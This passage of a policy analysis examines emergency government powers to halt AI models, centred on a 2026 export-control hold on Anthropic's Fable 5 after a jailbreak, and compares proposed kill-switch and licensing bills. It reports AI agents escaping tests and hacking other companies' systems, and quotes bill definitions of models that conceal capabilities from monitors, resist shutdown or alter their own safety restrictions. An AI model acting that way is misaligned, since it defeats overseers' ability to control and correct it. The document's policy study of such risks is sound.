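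The time between uses has also varied too much to predict reliably when a power will be reused. Roosevelt closed the banks 16 years after the 1917 act, and Nixon imposed his surcharge 38 years after that. The Commerce Department went from using "is informed" letters for Nvidia's chips to using them for Anthropic's models in less than four years.

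## The argument that a later government would reuse the power

Presidents have sometimes found new purposes for old emergency powers, though nobody knows how often. Critics of the June 2026 order expect the same to happen with the power to hold back AI models. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The power outlasts the government that first uses it.
2. Its legal conditions are loose enough to cover other purposes.
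3. Some later government will have such purposes.
4. The expected harm from that reuse exceeds the benefit of the hold.

Most people who make the argument defend the first three and say little about the fourth. But someone can expect officials to abuse a power and still think it worth having. For example, few people want to abolish the power of arrest, even though police sometimes abuse it.

### Who makes the argument and whom they fear

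Conservative writers mostly fear a future left-wing government. Zach Laidlaw, writing in The Blaze about Trump's executive order on AI, accepted that the administration might mean well but asked whether the next one would. He imagined the left blocking models that stated facts in conflict with its politics and calling those facts "misinformation". According to RedState's *Musk and Sacks Fought It. Trump Signed the AI Order Anyway* (2026), free-market conservatives had spent months warning that a voluntary review would become a "federal permission slip".

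Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials who control the release of a new model can demand concessions, because the developer earns nothing from the model until it is released. Today they might ask for proof that the model will not help build a cyberweapon, but a later government could ask the developer to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy.

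Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology, which turned registration into licensing. The example shows how officials can add conditions to an existing review. But the same party governed China throughout, so it is weak evidence of what happens when power changes hands. Chinese developers also could not turn to independent courts.

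Trump's critics think the abuse has already begun. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), Noble and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called his approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the group distrusts the administration because it has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology.

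The political scientist Henry Farrell puts some of the blame on earlier governments. In *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, published in Programmable Mutter, he argues that officials gained wide discretion over exports because they wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, and that Trump now uses that discretion to punish his enemies. If Farrell is right, Trump's government was already reusing a power from earlier governments when it issued the June order.

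The journalist Robert Wright warned in his newsletter, Nonzero, that a president could use the most powerful AI for repression while keeping it away from rival centres of power. He still partly defended the hold on Fable 5, because he also feared that someone would get past its safeguards and use it to design a biological weapon.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that the June order could set the default rules for later administrations, including secret criteria, very short notice and private negotiations. It focuses less on who holds office.

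### What a later government would inherit

A later government could inherit a statute, a legal precedent or a set of working arrangements with developers. Imposing a hold affects each one differently.

The June order relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. Trump's successor will inherit the act unless Congress repeals it, and that would be true even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. The risk that a later government will reuse a power therefore gives officials little reason to leave an existing statute unused. It matters much more when Congress is considering a new statute, because Congress can keep the power from later governments by not creating it.

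Whether the order set a precedent is less clear. On the evening the controls were lifted, Quinn Slack, chief executive of the software start-up Amp, told a rally of about 50 tech workers that the government had set a "dangerous precedent", according to Mint's *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*. The order does not bind judges, but government lawyers can now cite it as a case in which the Commerce Department restricted the use of a hosted model and the developer obeyed.

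The order also departed from the previous administration's practice. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy under Biden, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that officials had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because they worried about the effect on business inside the United States. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the country, and a later official who wants to do the same now has a precedent.

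Using a power can also weaken it, if a court then rules against the government. When the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, it denied that use of the law to every later president as well as to Trump. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, complained that opponents would use the ruling against future governments trying to improve people's lives, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. A ruling for Legion LegalTech against the June order could have narrowed export law in the same way, but the case ended without one.

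Working arrangements include lists of approved users, developers' promises of early access, and routines for shutting down a model. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in less than five hours. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the government approved users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even a limited launch.

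A later government could change these arrangements without amending any published text. An official might remove a company from an access list with a phone call, and outsiders might never learn of it. But a new government can abandon the arrangements just as easily, and developers that distrust it can stop cooperating.

Technical changes may last longer. If developers start verifying users' citizenship to avoid another worldwide shutdown, the next export order will harm Americans less. It will also be easier to impose, because fewer voters will notice it.

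### Four cases under existing law

Whether the legal conditions are loose enough depends on what a later government wants. The table covers a hosted model from an American developer.

| Case | Export-control letter | IEEPA | Request backed by a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hold a model before an election, calling it a source of misinformation | Blocks Americans only if the developer cannot tell them from foreigners | Weak, because the Berman Amendment protects information | Quick and quiet, but probably unlawful if officials coerce the developer |
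| Officials hold back a favoured company's rival | Fits well, because a letter can name one company | Covers only the rival's foreign business | Fits well, through reviews and access lists |
| The public loses a model while the state keeps it | Possible, because US agencies are not foreign persons | Possible for foreign users only | Fits well, because the government already gets models first |
| The developer loses control of a model | Poor, because Americans can keep running it | Fails if the threat is domestic | Probably works while the developer can still shut the model down |

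Suppose that in October 2028 officials object to what a popular model tells voters. They could send the developer an export-control letter, saying that Russian intelligence was using the model to write propaganda. The developer could not easily contest their evidence in court, but it could argue that the order suppressed political speech just before an election, when courts have most reason to protect it. A judge might well suspend the order within days.

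The officials might still win by acting quickly. An 18-day hold starting on 20 October 2028 would last until election day, 7 November. A private request would be safer for them, because a judge can't block it if nobody reveals it. But voters could switch to another model and get similar answers, so the officials would need to silence several developers at once. Laidlaw's scenario is possible, but it faces the strongest constitutional objections of the four.

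A government could much more easily hold back a rival of a company it favours. Lutnick's letter named one developer, gave no reason and did not restrict comparable models. The rival could allege retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic successfully did in California over its supply-chain designation, but it would need evidence of the officials' motives. If they simply preferred a competitor, or were influenced by its donations, the rival might have no speech on which to base the claim.

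Short delays also hurt developers in this industry. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day hold would therefore take up more than half of the typical time before the company's next model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, warns that the current system is ripe for cronyism because officials can act against a company without publishing their criteria or reasons. Nobody has shown that favouritism caused the June order, but the order shows how little officials would have to disclose if it did.

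The law also does little to stop the state from keeping a model it denies to the public. No general rule requires the government to give up a model while others wait for it, and a rated order under the Defense Production Act could compel a developer to supply it. Wright pointed out that while Fable 5 was offline, the administration had access to a Mythos model and the public had neither. He found no evidence that Trump had used the Mythos model against domestic opponents.

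The framework for reviewing new models could make this advantage routine. If a developer released a model every 49 days and the government had exclusive access to each one for 30 days, then about 60% of the time officials would have a model that outsiders lacked. Officials have good reasons to want early access, such as testing the model and repairing government systems. But the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what else officials are allowed to do with it.

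O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why such access could matter more as AI improves. A president currently depends on human staff to carry out orders, and they may refuse or tell the press. AI systems built to obey would do neither, and they could act faster than courts can respond. These dangers come mainly from how the government uses AI, but they grow if the government has better systems than the people trying to check its power.

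Existing law is least useful against a model that its developer can no longer control, such as one that ignores instructions and copies itself to other computers. An export-control letter would restrict foreign users, who are not the problem, and might lock out foreign engineers who could help. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the power to close communications facilities requires a war or a threat of war.

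The developer would probably want to shut the model down anyway, so a government request might be enough if the developer were still able to do it. If copies were running elsewhere, the government would need cloud companies to help, and it would need warrants to act on other people's computers. A federal court in Texas allowed something similar in April 2021, when it let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers without first telling their owners.

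Export law is therefore more useful to an official who wants to hurt one company than to one facing an escaped model. Its restrictions are based on who receives a technology and where they are, but the danger from an escaped model does not depend on its users' nationality.

### Whether a later government would want to

Under the current government, the stated aim of export controls has already widened in about four months from fixing one fault in one model to securing AI companies' cooperation in general. In June officials said they wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with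 developers, but he was answering a question rather than announcing a policy.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect presidents to rely more on emergency powers as AI creates fast-moving security threats. This would give officials more opportunities to abuse those powers, though it would not necessarily lead to more abuse.

The risk of abuse also adds up over time. If each president had an independent 10% chance of abusing the power in a four-year term, the chance of at least one abuse in five terms would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the chance per term were 2%, it would be just under 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, but this growing risk is why critics worry so much about powers that never expire.

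Loesel claims that a control over releases will "inevitably" become a political tool for the government that inherits it. "Inevitably" is too strong, since some presidents have left alarming powers unused. Some later official will probably want to misuse the power, but will also need lawyers to approve the order and developers to obey it.

### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Even if a later government would abuse the power, only part of that risk counts against a particular hold. The hold is worth imposing if

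*B* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Here *B* is the hold's safety benefit minus its immediate drawbacks, and *H* is the harm that a later abuse of the power would do. The chance of that abuse is *p*₁ if the government imposes the hold and *p*₀ if it does not. If a hold raised the chance from 36% to 41%, its opponents could attribute only the increase of five percentage points to it, not the whole 41% risk.

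Critics tend to argue that a later government is likely to use the power if the current one does (*p*₁). They also need to show that a later government would be clearly less likely to use it if the current one doesn't (*p*₀), which is hard if the statute already exists and somebody has already used it. Their argument is stronger against the first use of a power than the tenth, and stronger still against a new statute.

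### What a delay buys

The best evidence on the benefit of a hold comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for an early Mythos model. The first members were about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic started the programme by choice, but the programme tested the main safety argument for a hold, which is that defenders can repair software before attackers get a similar tool.

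The first results came in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In early June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

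Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Anthropic said that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, that its count probably left out some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data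 seemed "fishy", and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

Later figures suggest that the 90-day period was not the main reason. By 9 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

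VulnCheck's count understates how useful the programme was. Its total includes duplicates and withdrawn reports, and its 217 fixes evidently exclude much of what partners repaired in their own products, since Mozilla alone made 271 repairs. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that a delay helps companies with paid security staff far more than it helps volunteers.

Defenders can do some of this work without a hold. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. A hold can be credited only with the repairs that defenders would not have made in time without it.

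The number of repairs is also an imperfect measure of safety. Of roughly 95,000 software flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had been added to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Fixing a few of those could matter more than fixing thousands of others.

Users also have to install the fixes, and attackers study them to learn what the flaws were. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Google found at least one operation that could turn a new patch into a working attack without human help. A burst of fixes during a hold could therefore put people who are slow to update at greater risk.

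The June order was a poor way to give defenders time to fix flaws. It lasted 18 days, about long enough to patch one round of serious flaws, but defenders could not use Mythos 5 for the first 14 days. A staged release, like the preview of GPT-5.6, lets defenders work with the model while most attackers wait. Either kind of delay gives defenders little extra time if Anthropic was right in May that many companies would soon have similar models.

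Repair time matters less for other dangers. No equivalent of a software patch can protect people from a new biological weapon, so a short hold on a model that might help design one would mainly give the developer time to improve its safeguards. If the fear is loss of control over the model, a delay helps only if researchers can find and correct the fault before release.

### Whether a determined successor would act anyway

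One reply to the reuse argument is that restraint now would not stop a determined successor. Trump's record supports this, because he did not need to inherit a working system to create his own. He revoked Biden's reporting rule for AI developers within hours of taking office, then built his own review system 16 months later. McGuire noted that the administration was not enforcing Biden's export controls on models when it imposed new ones on Anthropic.

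Leicht goes further in *Locked Down*, arguing that governments will not tolerate the unrestricted release of highly capable models. He notes that officials accepted even Fable 5 only after long talks about its safeguards. If he is right, later governments will impose holds whatever this one does, and *p*₀ will be close to *p*₁. But that would make holds likely, not abuses. Delaying every dangerous model for testing is not what Laidlaw or Wright fears.

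The reply is also weaker for less determined officials. Legal doubts made President Hoover hesitate to close the banks in 1933. A tested legal theory, a list of approved users and developers accustomed to obeying would make it easier for a hesitant official to order the next hold. The Atlantic Council accepts that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, but argues that it would give companies and courts a clear standard to cite.

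### Whether refusing a proper power leads to worse improvisation

Another reply is that a government without a suitable power will improvise with an unsuitable one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted this in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* in May 2026, after the White House objected to wider access to Mythos. He argued that officials who fail to prepare for a crisis end up taking worse measures in haste. Lawfare also warned that the country had no reliable process for resolving disagreements about frontier AI. A few weeks later, the government used an export rule to respond to a jailbreak.

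Londoño, who opposes licensing AI models, partly agrees. He argues that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would regulate AI badly but would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals, neither of which the current system does. Wright likes the idea of licensing frontier models but wants Congress to design the system.

Loesel would rather keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI, which already evaluates models before release, to avoid creating a new power to block them. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it still received an order three days after the launch. Voluntary testing did not determine what officials would do when they disagreed with the developer.

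Even a suitable law might not have stopped the government from improvising. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this administration as preferring to govern with broad discretion and as little rulemaking and judicial review as possible. If Congress gave the president a narrow power over AI models but left export law unchanged, a later government could still choose whichever power had fewer conditions, much as President Truman chose not to use the Taft-Hartley Act in the steel strike.

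## Laws that would create a limited power to stop a model

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 the day before. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to take Fable 5 offline, without most of the safeguards Amodei had asked for.

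Amodei had supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written too early might miss the real dangers. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that an early Mythos model's skill at hacking convinced him the dangers had arrived. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. It could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He told ABC News that the government should block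 unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

The June order concerned cyberattacks, so the power Amodei proposed would have covered it. But officials would first have needed an outside assessment, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter.

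### A timetable for an emergency order

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews each frontier model for 30 days before release, and to give the government a separate emergency power based on the agency's findings. His proposal, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), would give the agency 72 hours to check a credible report of an acute threat. The agency could then issue a temporary order, get independent validation, and produce a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

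The remedy would depend on what the agency found. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency might limit who could use it and require better logging. The agency would restrict access temporarily if people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, and would issue an emergency order only for an acute national-security threat.

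Amazon's finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, so under Rasser's plan the agency would have had until Sunday to test it. Congress would not have needed to decide in advance whether the jailbreak was narrow, as Anthropic believed, or exposed the full hacking abilities of Mythos, as David Sacks believed. The agency could have ordered a patch while Fable 5 stayed online if it agreed with Anthropic, or restricted the model if it agreed with Sacks.

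Three days is very short, given that developers test their models for months. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one claim against results from its earlier review. That is plausible for a jailbreak, which testers can try to reproduce. The White House was reportedly also worried in June that a China-linked group had gained access to a model, and a suspicion like that would be much harder to check.

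The agency would need far more staff than the government now has for this work. Rasser would build it around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that equipping CAISI properly would cost about $84 million a year.

The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work between existing bodies. CAISI would assess the model, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict it only if CAISI issued a written finding. An emergency suspension would require a finding of broad, ongoing harm, which would have to reach four congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

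In the June hold, the requirement to make a finding before the order would have mattered more than a 30-day expiry or Rasser's written determination, because it would have forced officials to put their evidence in writing before Fable 5 went offline. The hold lasted 18 days, so the expiry would not have shortened it and the determination would not yet have been due.

The Atlantic Council's proposal also divides the work between CAISI and the export-control bureau, but both answer to the Commerce secretary, who could pressure the testers whose finding he needed. Rasser would give the leaders of his proposed agency fixed, staggered terms, which would protect them only if the president could not fire them early. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection against early firing for an agency with a single head.

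### Limits for governors, and the objection to calling AI an emergency

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute is more worried that officials will declare an AI emergency before there is one. His proposals concern state governors, whose existing emergency laws mostly anticipate floods, fires and enemy attacks. He would limit their powers in four ways:

- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough.
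- **A vote.** The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days.
- **An end date.** A ratified declaration would expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would need another vote and fresh evidence.
- **A list of permitted tools.** The law would specify what a governor may do about an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property.

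These limits would still let a governor act in the first hours of a crisis. They would also restrict a short hold more than a 30-day expiry would, because the legislature would have to approve an 18-day hold before it ended.

Another article from the Cato Institute objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's speech of 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency. It warned that the claim could become a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real AI emergency came later, and that requiring permission for new technology would prevent its benefits as well as its harms.

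The warning about false alarms is weaker against a law with its own narrow trigger, because officials who can stop a model after a specific finding do not need to persuade the country that AI as a whole is an emergency. The objection about lost benefits applies to any hold, but a law that requires officials to use the mildest effective measure would reduce those losses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

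Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a developer to shut down a model. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

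The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It would apply only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut the system down, and report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

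The bill defines a covered incident as any of four things:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals what it can do, intends to do or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

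The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that such an incident had occurred. He would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and he would have to report it to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order, and it does not require Congress to vote on the order.

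A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if he did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force while he reconsidered it. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

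The bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Nobody had reported deaths or major damage, and Amazon's researchers appear to have found the jailbreak through testing, which the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes. The government's best argument would have been the clause on unintended goals. Read literally, it covers a jailbroken model, because the hacker's goal is not one Anthropic intended. But the clause's examples are of systems that resist control, such as one that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights. A judge would probably read the clause with those examples in mind, and officials would still need to show that someone had used the jailbreak outside a test.

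Fable 5 might also have been exempt because it was new. It had no revenue in 2025, so if "technology" means the particular model, its developer would not have met the $500 million threshold. The sponsors probably meant a company's large models as a group, but the wording allows either reading.

The bill has a similar gap for the hack that prompted it. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the agent combined released and unreleased OpenAI models and that the breach began inside a test. OpenAI could argue that the bill therefore would not cover the incident. DHS could answer that the test stopped being controlled once the agent escaped to another company's systems.

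The bill would do little to delay a release, because the power applies only after an incident. It also covers only companies that offer their systems through a hosted or similar service, so it would not cover a company that only published its models' weights.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

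### Who decides, a secretary or a judge

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, has a broader trigger. It would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess developers.

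The public evidence about Fable 5 does not obviously show an imminent catastrophe. But Lutnick, who signed the June letter, holds the office that would decide whether there was one. If he had found one, Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that he was wrong about a matter of national security.

In October Anthropic privately offered members of Congress a draft that would let a judge decide whether to stop a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, according to CNA's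 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The June order would have failed this test. Lutnick would have had to show a judge evidence of a very large, imminent harm before Anthropic lost its customers. A judge can act within hours if the evidence is strong, so this requirement need not slow the government in a real emergency.

The draft would also bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model. As reported, this bar does not cover the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Under the interpretation in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could act only by asking the judge, so it could no longer use an export-control letter to achieve the same result. Another Commerce secretary might argue that a licence requirement is not a suspension, so the final text would have to rule out that argument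 explicitly.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly in its shutdown and rulemaking powers. He could see a reason for weakening them, since they are the provisions that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected they were weaker because Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

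Anthropic may favor a limited power both because it has experienced two government actions that it considers unlawful and because a weak power would suit its business. Requiring a judge to decide first would protect every developer, including those the president dislikes. The high threshold for harm, however, could leave the government unable to act on a serious but smaller risk. Congress could require the judge's decision without adopting that threshold.

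In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a different compromise, a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. It would also require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. They had published no text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Without a known trigger or time limit, nobody can tell whether the bill would have allowed the June order.

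### California's emergency shutdown proposal

California may legislate before Congress does. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest developers keep a kill switch. In September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require one, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests and attacked other companies' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

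He released their recommendations on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards, independent organisations would verify that developers met them, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to his press release, which Random Lengths News published as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

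To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards the state's emergency office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* relayed these details from the Anadolu news agency.

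The power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Sacks says Anthropic did refuse to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Officials would still have struggled to justify a worldwide shutdown, because they would have needed compelling evidence of a catastrophe and would have had to consider milder measures, such as a stricter classifier. But the model would have gone offline before anyone tested their reasons, as it did in June.

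The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Members can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the first governor to hold the power, so Newsom has a practical reason to consider how a later government might use it.

Congress could also override a California law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reports and risk transparency. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state protections in place. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same subjects, though the company said in June that states should keep full authority if there was no strong federal law.

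### Bills that make waiting the default

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither measure would require an official to find that a model was dangerous. Once the rules were written, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

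*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, published by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Developers could argue that current models fit the first description but not the second. Under the bill, violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

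If Fable 5 had counted as advanced AI under this bill, Anthropic would have had to wait for the Commerce Department's rules before developing it and get approval before releasing it. The department would not have needed its June letter, and no one would have had to show that a jailbreak was serious.

The bill would also let a hostile successor keep the pause in place by leaving the new department's posts empty or never finishing its rules. Once the rules existed, he could delay approval for a company he disliked and approve its rival quickly. A president who opposed regulation could instead approve every model. The sponsors' summary names an advisory board of experts but gives no deadline for finishing the rules or deciding on a model.

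The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and President Trump could still veto it after Democrats take control in January 2027.

A milder Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that didn't comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action.

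Amodei still opposes a pause. On 30 November he published an outline of legislation that would give the government power to block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported Casar's reply that Congress must ban AI that humans cannot control. Amodei's waiting period would at least have a fixed end, and a later official could not extend it without changing the law.

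### Britain: a strict power that ministers avoided

Other countries already have emergency laws with some of the limits that Frazier and the Atlantic Council want. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including banning an activity or confiscating property. They can use the power when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and ministers must need the regulations urgently. It must also be the case that existing laws would be too slow or might be too weak to deal with it.

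The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down, and ministers cannot use them to change the Human Rights Act.

A major cyberattack could qualify as an emergency, because the act's examples of damage to human welfare include disruption to communications and to supplies of money and energy. A jailbreak that might help someone carry out such an attack is a much weaker case, since the emergency must at least be about to occur. Ministers would probably have lacked the power to ban Fable 5 based on the evidence made public in June.

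British ministers did not use these regulations in the act's first 20 years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 they imposed a national lockdown under public health law instead, which gave them 28 days, not counting parliamentary recesses, before Parliament had to approve the rules. They also got Parliament to pass a separate Coronavirus Act within a week. They could argue that the 2004 act was meant as a last resort and that other laws were adequate. But as a result, the strict limits Parliament had written for emergencies did not apply to the largest peacetime emergency in decades.

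### Canada: nine days of use and four years of argument

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has similar limits, and one government has invoked it. The cabinet can declare a national emergency only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively. It must put the declaration to both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and either house can end the emergency by voting it down. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government renews it. The government must hold an inquiry after an emergency ends.

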